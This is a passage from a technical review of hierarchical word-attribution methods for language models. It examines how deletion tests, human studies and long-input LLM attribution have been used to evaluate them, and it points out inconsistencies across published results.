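| not, good | very | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| all three | none | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For the negative label, leave-one-out ranks "not" first, then "good", then "very". Shapley values and the standalone scores that HEDGE uses both rank "not" first, then "very", then "good". Deleting the top word lowers the label's probability by 0.83 under all three methods. Deleting the top two lowers it by 0.38 under leave-one-out and by 0.76 under the others. Leave-one-out always finds the best single deletion, but it can choose the second word badly because it scores each word with the rest of the text in place. Here, it scored "good" with "not" still present. Averaged over all three steps, the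 AOPC is 0.53 for leave-one-out and 0.66 for the others.

For their second measure, log-odds, Chen and colleagues replace the top words with padding and average log[p(after)/p(before)]. Lower is better. Despite its name, the measure compares probabilities, not odds. It is more sensitive than AOPC to changes in small probabilities. For example, falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 0.01 give similar AOPCs (0.80 and 0.89) but log-odds scores of −2.2 and −4.5.

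Neither measure concerns interactions, so Chen and colleagues added a cohesion score. It measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when the words of the top-scored span are scattered through the rest of the text. Zhang and colleagues also used this test on their interaction trees. Chen and colleagues average the fall over 100 shuffles.

### Turning clusters into a list of words

Computing AOPC requires deleting a fixed number of words, but a hierarchy contains overlapping clusters of different sizes. Each paper handles this differently.

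For HEDGE, Chen and colleagues rank only the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy. Each word's score comes from feeding that word to the model alone, which doesn't require a tree, so all three possible trees for "not very good" would get the same AOPC. Chen and colleagues present AOPC and log-odds as tests of their scoring formula, and the results are not evidence about the hierarchy.

HE, the method that can merge distant words, does use its clusters in the test. In the published version, Ju and colleagues sort the clusters by score and delete whole clusters from the top, skipping any that would exceed the word limit. In the 2022 preprint, they instead divide each cluster's score equally among its words and delete the words with the highest shares. Suppose the limit is two words, and three separate clusters of three, two and one words score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The published rule skips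 the three-word cluster and deletes the pair. Under the preprint's rule, the shares are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 per word, so the single word is deleted first, then one word from the pair.

Even the published rule tests only the lower part of the tree. In a 20-word sentence, deleting 10% of the words removes two, and deleting 20% removes four. Clusters of more than four words therefore can't affect the result, although a reader would need those larger clusters to see one half of a review outweigh the other.

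For PE, the method based on hyperbolic space, Chen, Li and colleagues rank single words by

score = leave-one-out − β₁ · (distance from the predicted label's central point) − β₂ · (depth in the grammar probe)

This doesn't use PE's tree either. They chose the settings β₁ and β₂ by searching over values from 0 to 0.5.

### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on three kinds of classifier, using SST-2 and 2,000 reviews sampled from IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. The table shows AOPC after deleting the top 20% of words. "Sampled Shapley" estimates Shapley values from 100 samples.

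| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 | 0.458 | 0.783 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 | 0.441 | 0.630 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.462 | 0.355 | 0.450 | 0.757 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | 0.223 | 0.360 | 0.542 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.764 |

HEDGE came first in every column and also on log-odds, but its lead over leave-one-out on SST-2 was small. When Chen and colleagues deleted fewer words, leave-one-out sometimes did better. They suspect this is because leave-one-out picks single words in a way that matches the test, and the example above supports their explanation.

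These results are surprising because Jin and colleagues found that the scores words get when fed to BERT one at a time agree poorly with a linear classifier's weights. HEDGE scores words in almost the same way, so a method that does badly on one test can still come first on another.

HEDGE had higher cohesion scores than ACD on the LSTM, with 0.020 against 0.015 on SST-2 and 0.050 against 0.038 on IMDB. HEDGE's cohesion was much higher on BERT, at 0.124 on SST-2, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that BERT makes more use of context. But the score doesn't control for span length. Scattering a long span disturbs more of the sentence than scattering a short one, and Chen and colleagues note elsewhere that both methods can rank very long spans highest. A comparison with random spans of the same length would show how much of the score comes from broken word order alone.

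Ju and colleagues tested HE on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI, the dataset of text pairs. They removed 10% and 20% of the words, both by deleting them and by replacing them with padding, which gives eight results for each method. The table shows the falls in percentage points.

| Method | SST-2, 20% deleted | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HE with LIME | 61.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
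| HE with leave-one-out | 56.3 | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| LIME | 55.8 | 78.9 | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 42.0 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 39.0 | 61.1 | 47.9 |

Both versions of HE beat the word-level methods they build on, by 11.1 points for leave-one-out and 6.0 for LIME. However, HE with leave-one-out was barely ahead of ordinary LIME, and on MNLI it lost to LIME in three of the four settings. The MNLI result is disappointing because combinations of distant words should matter most in text pairs.

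The lead of HE with LIME also depends on how Ju and colleagues selected the results. Because LIME scores from different levels of the tree aren't comparable, they computed AOPC for each level separately and kept the best. To compensate, they ran ordinary LIME ten times and kept the best run. These selections may not help the two methods equally. If the levels include the bottom one, which is just LIME, HE can never do worse than the LIME run it started from.

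Chen, Li and colleagues compared PE with six other methods on BERT, using the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and TREC, a set of questions sorted by type of answer. These are the AOPCs after deleting the top 20% of words.

| Method | Rotten Tomatoes | TREC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PE | 0.352 | 0.220 |
| HE with LIME | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| HEDGE | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.092 |
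| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.117 | 0.087 |
| ASIV | 0.113 | 0.106 |

On Yelp, PE scored 0.138 and HE with LIME 0.075. PE's lead is large, but the table omits the most informative baseline, plain leave-one-out, which PE's word score uses with two adjustments. Chen, Li and colleagues removed each part of the formula in turn, and removing the leave-one-out part hurt most. They didn't remove both adjustments together, so much of PE's advantage could come from using leave-one-out in a test that favours it.

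### The same method gets different scores in different papers

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also tested HEDGE and leave-one-out on SST-2. This allows a comparison of four sets of experiments, all of which used BERT and deleted the top 20% of words from film reviews.

| Method | HEDGE tests | Logic-trap tests | HE tests | PE tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
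| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.441 | 0.134 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.541 | 0.420 | – |
| LIME | 0.134 | – | 0.558 | – |
| HE with leave-one-out | – | – | 0.563 | 0.117 |
| HE with LIME | – | – | 0.619 | 0.195 |

LIME scores far below HEDGE in the first column and well above it in the third. Leave-one-out scores slightly below HEDGE in two columns and clearly above it in another. HE with leave-one-out falls from 0.563 to 0.117, although the SST-2 sentences come from the same collection of reviews as Rotten Tomatoes. HEDGE's AOPC was also far lower in Lu and colleagues' tests. Its cohesion on BERT in Zhang and colleagues' tests was about a quarter of the original figure.

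One known cause is that each group trained its own classifier, with accuracies on SST-2 ranging from 86.4% to 92.4%. Another is that the groups used different rules to turn clusters into words.

A baseline's score can change even between versions of the same paper. LIME averaged 56.2 in Ju and colleagues' preprint and 62.5 in the published paper, while the averages for leave-one-out, HEDGE and ACD stayed the same. Ju and colleagues mention keeping the best of ten LIME runs only in the published paper, which probably explains the increase, though they don't say so. HE averaged 62.8 in the preprint, 6.6 points above LIME, but its lead would have been 0.3 points against the later LIME figure.

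Choosing the best run can't explain why LIME did so badly in the HEDGE tests, since even the preprint's LIME reached 0.497 in the same setting. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIME can't fully explain a network as deep as BERT. The later results make this unlikely, because Ju and colleagues also used BERT. A difference in LIME's settings, such as the number of masked copies, seems more plausible to me than a failure of the method, but no one has tested this.

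The low scores in the PE tests are also unexplained. Chen, Li and colleagues don't describe how they turned HE's clusters into words. They also list the average text length as 64 for both film reviews and TREC questions, which looks like the length every text was padded to. If padding counted as words, some methods' deletions may have removed padding instead of real words, but this is a guess.

### Every model has its own limits

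Edin and colleagues found a further reason not to compare AOPCs between models, which is that the highest and lowest possible values depend on the model. They show this with two functions of four inputs, all switched on:

- OR model: 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- AND model: 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

In the OR model, deleting one input of a pair changes nothing, so the best deletion order gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.6. In the AND model, deleting either input disables the pair, so the average fall is 0.925 for the best order and 0.65 for the worst. The best ranking for the OR model therefore gets a lower AOPC than the worst ranking for the AND model.

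Trained networks differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling each result:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For "not very good", the limits are 0.18 and 0.66, so leave-one-out's average of 0.53 becomes 0.74. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which is feasible only for short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues keep only a few of the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most data sets, but news articles needed 1,000, perhaps because some words have an effect only when several are deleted together.

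Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a column of the table above than across columns. Rescaling uses the same limits for every method on any one text, so it wouldn't settle the disagreement about LIME.

### Judging one attribution method by another

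Ju and colleagues describe three "logic traps" in evaluating attribution scores. The most relevant one here is that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. If the test deletes only one word, the fall it measures is that word's leave-one-out score, so a high AOPC may show only that a method resembles leave-one-out.

To demonstrate this, they varied how the test altered the text and compared leave-one-out, HEDGE and input marginalisation, Kim and colleagues' method of replacing a word with likely alternatives. Higher numbers are better in every column.

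| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced using BERT | Unimportant words padded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare methods at all.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. The last column not only alters the text differently from the others but also keeps the important words instead of removing them. HEDGE scores words by what they do alone, so it makes sense that it wins a test of whether the top words are sufficient and loses a test of whether they are necessary. Each result shows how the model behaves under one kind of change, but none of them measures faithfulness in general.

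Two years later, Ju and colleagues used AOPC to evaluate HE. They defend the choice by noting that the measure is widely used, that they tested both deletion and padding, and that they introduced no new way of scoring words that might suit the test. The second point is weaker than it seems, because both tests remove words, as leave-one-out and LIME do.

Removing words also produces text unlike the classifier's training data, and the MNLI results suggest that this matters. A fall of 87.3 points leaves the predicted label with an average probability of at most 12.7%, although a model with no evidence for any of the three labels would give each about 33%. The shortened texts therefore push the model towards another label, either because the deletion changed the meaning or because the model reacts oddly to broken text, and AOPC can't separate these causes.

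Researchers still use deletion tests to rank attribution methods for large language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from the prompt in order of their scores, and its method scored best in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions.

### Human labels and stability

Treating human explanations as the correct answer is also a mistake. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then blanked out the questions and left the documents and options in place. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of this model would often give the question little weight, and a human judge would mark that explanation wrong.

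Tests of stability can also mislead, because a model may reach the same prediction in a different way after a few words are replaced with synonyms. Some researchers call an attribution method unreliable if its scores change in such cases, but the change may reflect a real difference in how the model reached its prediction. To test this, Ju and colleagues built a classifier that first selects 20% of the words in a sentence and then sees only those words, so its selection shows which information it used. They searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection but not the prediction. They could make the new selection share no words with the old one in 31.8% of SST-2 sentences by replacing 10% of the words, and in 50.5% by replacing 20%.

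This was a deliberate search for bad cases, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording has such an effect, but it does show that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju and colleagues suggest testing stability on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The assumption they criticise is still common. The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* describes tests that count more stable scores as more faithful. Singh and colleagues report that ACD is robust to adversarial changes, but this is also weak evidence of faithfulness, and it comes from images of digits, not text.

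### Random words and equal numbers of words

The HEDGE, HE and PE tables don't report how far deleting random words lowers the probability. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of an AOPC score comes from the choice of words and how much from the damage that deleting any words does to the text.

*ICE* makes this comparison for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It keeps the top-scored 20% of a text's tokens, removes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

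In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, the win rate was below 50%, or worse than random, when the test deleted the other tokens. Half of those 18 were between 45% and 50%, which is about equal to random but still a poor result for an explanation.

The method of removing tokens also mattered. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on pairs of sentences, the win rate was 86.4% when the test deleted tokens but 42.6% when it replaced them with tokens from other texts. For a Qwen model on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Similar rates under both methods are better evidence than a high rate under one, because the methods make the text unnatural in different ways.

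A cluster contains more words than a single word does, so a fair comparison must also delete the same number of words for each. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) did this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of spans, counting only distinct words. They used BERT and BART, another transformer, on tasks that compare two texts. When they deleted the top-scored words, single words changed the prediction most in 7 of 12 cases, pairs of words in 5 and pairs of spans in none. When they kept only the top-scored words, pairs of spans preserved the prediction best in 7 cases.

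Deleting a span wastes some deletions on words that make it readable but don't affect the prediction. Those words may help when the model's only input is the span. This suggests that deletion tests undervalue readable clusters, though Sun and colleagues scored each pair of spans by averaging the interactions between its words rather than scoring the clusters directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same control and adds a random baseline with the same number of words.

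A related problem affects softer tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the prediction changes less. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by raising every score to a power that makes the average equal to a chosen target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 60% of the words on average, but their squares keep 42%. With this correction, the paper's gradient method did well at finding words whose removal changes the output of Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best when the test kept the top words instead.

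### What a test of the tree would need

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included such changes. Ordinary BERT classifiers fail the second condition when a test deletes words or replaces them with padding, because their task training contains only whole texts.

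The first condition could apply to every cluster in a tree, which would test much more than a ranking of words. Suppose either of two words is enough for a prediction, so removing only one changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by 1. Edin and colleagues point out that no additive scores can match all three effects, because each word would have to score 0 and their sum would have to be 1. A hierarchy can match them by giving the pair its own score of 1.

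But leave-one-out cluster scores would pass this test automatically, because leave-one-out defines a cluster's score as the effect of removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes the same circularity in tests of whether word scores add up to the change in output, because some methods are designed to make them add up. Zhang and colleagues' logical functions and Jumelet and Zuidema's artificial languages avoid the problem, because the correct groups don't depend on any attribution method. However, methods that succeed there may not succeed on networks trained on ordinary text.

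## What people can do with a hierarchy

Developers can use a hierarchy to find where a model misread a sentence. Singh and colleagues ran ACD on an LSTM that had classified a negative film review as positive. The review said that "a great ensemble cast" couldn't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The LSTM correctly scored the first phrase as positive and the second, including the negation, as negative. The score went wrong only when the two phrases were combined, so Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

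The tree shows where the mistake is, but a developer has to compare the phrases' joint score with the sum of their separate scores to see whether an interaction caused it. If the phrases scored 3 and −2 separately, they could score 1 together without interacting. The fault would then be a missing interaction, because the second phrase should have cancelled the praise but didn't in the LSTM.

Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare two models on the same positive review. BERT classified it correctly, and its hierarchy showed "not a bad" as a key phrase. An LSTM did not capture the interaction between "not" and "bad", and misclassified the review because of "bad". The two models differed in the same way on a review containing "never fails".

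In another example from Chen and colleagues, an LSTM classified a negative review as positive, and two methods explained the error differently. HEDGE showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive, while ACD gave "bravura" and "emptiness" the opposite signs. Chen and colleagues call ACD's signs incorrect, but they were judging by what the words mean to people, and a network that misclassified the review may not have treated the words that way.

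These are all selected examples. Neither paper measures how often a hierarchy leads a developer to the real cause of an error, or whether fixing that cause improves the model.

### Extracting rules from a classifier

Jin and colleagues used hierarchies to find phrases that work as classification rules. They applied ACD's merging procedure with SCD scores to an LSTM that labels the relation between two named entities, then kept the clusters that scored above a threshold. The procedure avoids scoring every possible phrase. For the sibling relation, it found the pattern "a sister, O-Person", where O-Person stands for the second person's name, in a sentence where contextual decomposition missed it.

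Other patterns included "chief engineer of the [ORGANIZATION]" for an organisation's senior members and "a [NUMBER] man" for a person's age. Context-independent scores suit this purpose because a rule should describe how a phrase usually affects the prediction. A reader can test such a rule by writing new sentences that contain the pattern.

Jin and colleagues don't report such a test. On this data set they explained only correct predictions, so the examples can't show how often the LSTM applies a rule where it doesn't hold.

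Singh and colleagues averaged each phrase's ACD score over all its occurrences in a set of reviews. Counting the full stop as a word, the top five-word phrases included "a pretty amazing accomplishment." and "ultimately a pointless endeavor." Most phrases of that length probably occur only once, so their average is a single score.

### Training a classifier to rely less on group names

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used SOC scores to change a model as well as to explain it. Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech in posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The classifier reacted strongly to group names, and it flagged a New York Times sentence that described ethnic hatred without expressing any. When they averaged SOC scores over the test posts, "jews", "muslim" and "mexican" were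 among the 20 words that contributed most to the hate label.

Deleting such names from every text reduces false alarms, but the classifier then misses more real hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual classification error, φ(w) is the SOC score of a group name w, and the sum runs over the names in the text that appear on a list of 25. The setting α controls the strength of the penalty. Because SOC averages over other possible neighbours, the penalty discourages the model from treating a name as hateful in general, but still lets the name matter in a particular context. A penalty on plain occlusion scores discourages the model from using the name at all in the sentence being classified, even if that sentence is hateful.

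To measure false alarms, they ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that mention these groups, and assumed none contained hate speech. The table shows percentages, averaged over ten training runs. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

| Method | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
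| Group names deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the names did and kept recall about nine points higher. The lighter penalty gave the best F1, but its 1.6-point lead over ordinary BERT is small compared with BERT's standard deviation of 3.1 between runs. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the stronger penalty lowered false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6% and left F1 almost unchanged.

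Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments and confirmed only part of this. On Gab, the lighter penalty again helped, raising F1 from 60.1% to 64.2% and lowering false alarms from 29.5% to 25.4%. On Stormfront, the stronger penalty increased false alarms from 8.1% to 9.1%. On a new set of Twitter posts, the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%, but the occlusion penalty raised it to 69.1%, so sampling the neighbours brought no benefit there.

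This is the most practical use of the scores so far, but it hardly involves the hierarchy. The penalty applies to single words, and Kennedy and colleagues used trees only to show how the explanation of a post changed after training.

### Choosing the better model

The papers that introduced ACD, SOC and HEDGE each include a study with human subjects. For ACD, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students from their own institution who had all taken a machine learning class. The students compared ACD with contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion on film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

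In one task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models. The weaker model was a copy of the other with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of two predictions from each model. Each model got one of its two predictions right, so students couldn't just choose the model with the correct answer. They answered three such questions for every combination of method and data set, 36 in all.

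On film reviews, students did best with ACD, and only ACD and contextual decomposition beat guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over contextual decomposition was not. The study was too small to detect a modest difference. Eleven students gave 33 answers per method on film reviews, so even if we treat the answers as independent, two methods would need to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

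Shuffling weights is also an unusual way to make a model worse. It adds noise, so a student can choose the model whose colours look more sensible, but a model that has learned a misleading shortcut might still produce a tidy explanation.

### Ranking explanations by trust

In the other task, the students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on film reviews and photographs, with p-values below 0.005. On digits, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion only.

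Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions by the more accurate model, so more trust was always the right response. A useful explanation should also reduce trust when the model is wrong, and the task couldn't measure that. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier user studies, that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system's decisions whether or not those decisions are correct.

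Jin and colleagues repeated the ranking task with their own methods but did not report how many subjects took part. For BERT on SST-2, subjects ranked SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM that labels relations, they ranked SCD significantly above contextual decomposition and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶).

In the SST-2 comparison, all the scores appeared on the same parse trees, so subjects were responding to differences in the scores, not in the choice of clusters. GradSHAP ranked low even though its additive scores had correlated fairly well with human phrase ratings. People may notice when a score in a tree fails to reverse as it should, even if the error barely affects that correlation.

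### Guessing the prediction

Chen and colleagues used a more objective task, asking people to guess the model's prediction. Nine crowd workers saw film reviews with explanations from different methods. For each explanation they answered "positive", "negative" or "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The coherence score is the share of answers that matched the model's prediction, over 100 reviews.

For an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.89, LIME 0.85, leave-one-out 0.82, ACD 0.68 and KernelSHAP 0.56. HEDGE's lead over LIME is four reviews in 100, which could easily be chance. Its lead over ACD is much larger, but the workers saw only each method's highest-scoring word or phrase of at most five words, not its tree. The study therefore tests whether a method can pick a telling phrase.

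HEDGE also has an advantage in this task because it scores a phrase by the model's prediction from that phrase alone. If the model classifies short phrases roughly as people do, people will be able to tell the label from a high-scoring phrase.

Another concern is that the workers could read the whole review. The LSTM was right about 87% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and understood every review would have scored about 0.87. The results for HEDGE on other models suggest that the workers did use the explanations:

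| Model | Accuracy | Coherence with HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.97 | 0.75 |

If workers had relied on the reviews alone, they would have matched BERT most often, because it was the most accurate model. Chen and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The five-word limit could also explain the pattern, since a short phrase poorly summarizes a model that combines evidence from a whole review.

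A condition without explanations would have shown how much the phrases helped. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) included such a condition in a study of a different kind of explanation. Participants first classified each text unaided, then used an explanation to predict the model's output.

### The tree or the phrase scores

None of the three studies separates the value of the tree from the value of better phrase scores. The comparison between ACD and contextual decomposition on film reviews comes closest, because the two methods score phrases in nearly the same way on small text models. ACD also selects which phrases to display and shows how they nest. This made students trust the model more, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them identify the better model.

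To test directly whether a tree helps people understand how a model combines words, researchers could show participants the same cluster scores as a tree and as a plain list of the top phrases. They would include predictions the model got wrong, and ask participants to predict how the model would respond to an edited sentence, such as one with its "not" removed. If the tree helps, participants should predict the model's responses more accurately with it than with the list.

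### Studies of grouped explanations since 2024

More recent studies cover newer models and longer texts, but they compare sizes or choices of groups instead of testing a full hierarchy. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of news summaries. The practitioners had no significant preference between scores for whole sentences and a version that divided some sentences into phrases. They did significantly prefer one attribution method over another, so a tiny sample alone does not explain the lack of preference here. The survey did not measure what practitioners learned from the explanations.

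People seem to care how the words are grouped. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets users choose the groups. In one example, GPT-4o mini advised against a restaurant for a customer who wouldn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences showed roughly which passages mattered. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", the new scores showed that the model had used the fact that the restaurant served only steak tartare.

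Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four machine-learning experts then compared them with automatic ones. The experts chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, against 28% for the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues and 8% for SHAP's partition explainer. With only four judges, these percentages are imprecise, and people may prefer groups that match their own reading even when the model combines words differently. To limit this second problem, CafGa plots how the prediction changes as groups are removed or added. Its groups can't overlap, so they form one level of clusters, not a tree.

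Experts who tried the visual tool in *XALIGN* (2026), which explains predictions from numerical data, could easily see which features mattered. They found it harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction, because the effect of interactions between features remained unclear. Some suggested adding a summary in plain language.

Other researchers use models in place of human subjects. Sun and colleagues trained copies of BERT and BART to imitate the original model's predictions with the help of different explanations. Explanations based on interactions between pairs of spans helped the most. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the passage. The table shows how many percentage points the share of exact matches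 rose when GPT-5-mini was also given an explanation of the first answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and most important words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words were almost useless, which supports scoring larger units. But showing words along with the sentence was less helpful than showing the sentence alone, so more levels aren't always better. When Hong and Roth trained a smaller model on the explanations, the gains from sentence and word scores followed a different pattern. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used to test explanations can answer without using them. A person who can't work out the answer alone may therefore benefit from quite different explanations.

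## Long inputs and generated answers in large language models

A text classifier returns a score for each label, which masking can raise or lower. A large language model returns text, so anyone scoring clusters has to decide which number to explain. The model's input may also run to thousands of words, for example when a search engine has retrieved documents to help it answer a question, and it is then practical to compute far fewer scores.

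### Turning an answer into a number

The usual solution is to hold the model's original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when part of the input is missing. The model doesn't have to write anything new. The experimenter gives it the masked input followed by the original answer, and reads off the probability of each answer token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms:

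s(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the masked input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the answer. If the answer is a single token, this is the log-probability of a label, as in classification.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and masking a passage lowers the last one to 0.05. The average log-probability (using natural logs) falls by 0.77. In a 100-token answer with the same change to one token, it would fall by only 0.02, and the passage would look unimportant. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the total log-probability instead, which falls by 2.3 in both cases. Neither the average nor the total shows which passage supplied a particular name or date in the answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores the input separately for each answer token, but computes the scores on a nearest-neighbour model used in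 place of the language model.

Some companies give users only the model's text, not its probabilities. The experimenter then has to generate a new answer for each masked input and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures on a summarising model. Scores based on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their embeddings, came closest to those based on log-probabilities. The practitioners in their survey judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful, although they had no such advantage in the deletion tests.

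*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) also lets the model write new answers, but gives each word a separate score for each answer. It treats words as voters and scores each one by the average rise in an answer's probability when the word is added to the input, counting any fall as 0. A word that lowers an answer's probability therefore gets the same score as an irrelevant word, and its effect appears only in the scores for other answers.

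### Noise from sampling

The probability of a fixed answer is the same each time one computes it, apart from rounding. New answers vary, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out what this does to Shapley values. For an input with two passages, A and B, the values are

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

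φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(A)]

The term v(A) has a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels when we add the two scores. But if the experimenter runs the model on A twice and gets 0.6 and 0.4, the sum of the scores differs from the total effect of the input by 0.1.

Naudot and colleagues make the scores add up again by storing the first result for each set of passages and reusing it. This also reduces the number of runs, from 24 to 8 for an input with three passages. It doesn't make the scores more accurate, though, because one unrepresentative answer now affects every score that uses it. Averaging several answers for each set would reduce the noise but require several times as many runs.

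Noise affects interaction scores more than word scores. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a leave-one-out score, which combines two outputs, has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. This rises to 2σ for an interaction between two words, which combines four outputs, and to about 2.8σ for a three-way interaction, which combines eight. A method that builds its tree by looking for the strongest interaction will sometimes pick one that is strong only by chance.

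### The cost of a tree over 1,000 words

HE can merge any two clusters, so on a 1,000-word text it would compare 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs in its first round and 999² = 998,001 in total. Each comparison needs about one new run of the model, even if the program stores the model's earlier outputs. At one run per second, building the tree for a single answer would take more than eleven days.

Allowing only neighbours to merge cuts this to about 3,000 comparisons, or roughly an hour of computing. The finished tree still has 1,999 clusters, which is too many to read. Most methods for long inputs therefore start with large units and examine only a few of them closely.

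### From passages to sentences to words

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into large units, such as documents or paragraphs.
2. Score each unit by masking it or by running the model on different combinations of units.
3. Keep the units with the highest scores.
4. Divide those into smaller units and score them in turn, until the units are as small as the reader needs.

Liu and colleagues do this with leave-one-out scores. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Scoring every sentence directly takes one run on the full text and 100 runs on 99 sentences each, so the model processes 10,000 sentences. Scoring the paragraphs first takes one run on the full text and ten runs on 90 sentences each, or 1,000 sentences in all. If the experimenter then joins the two highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter text and scores their 20 sentences, the model processes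 another 400. The total is 1,400 sentences, about a seventh of the number processed in direct scoring.

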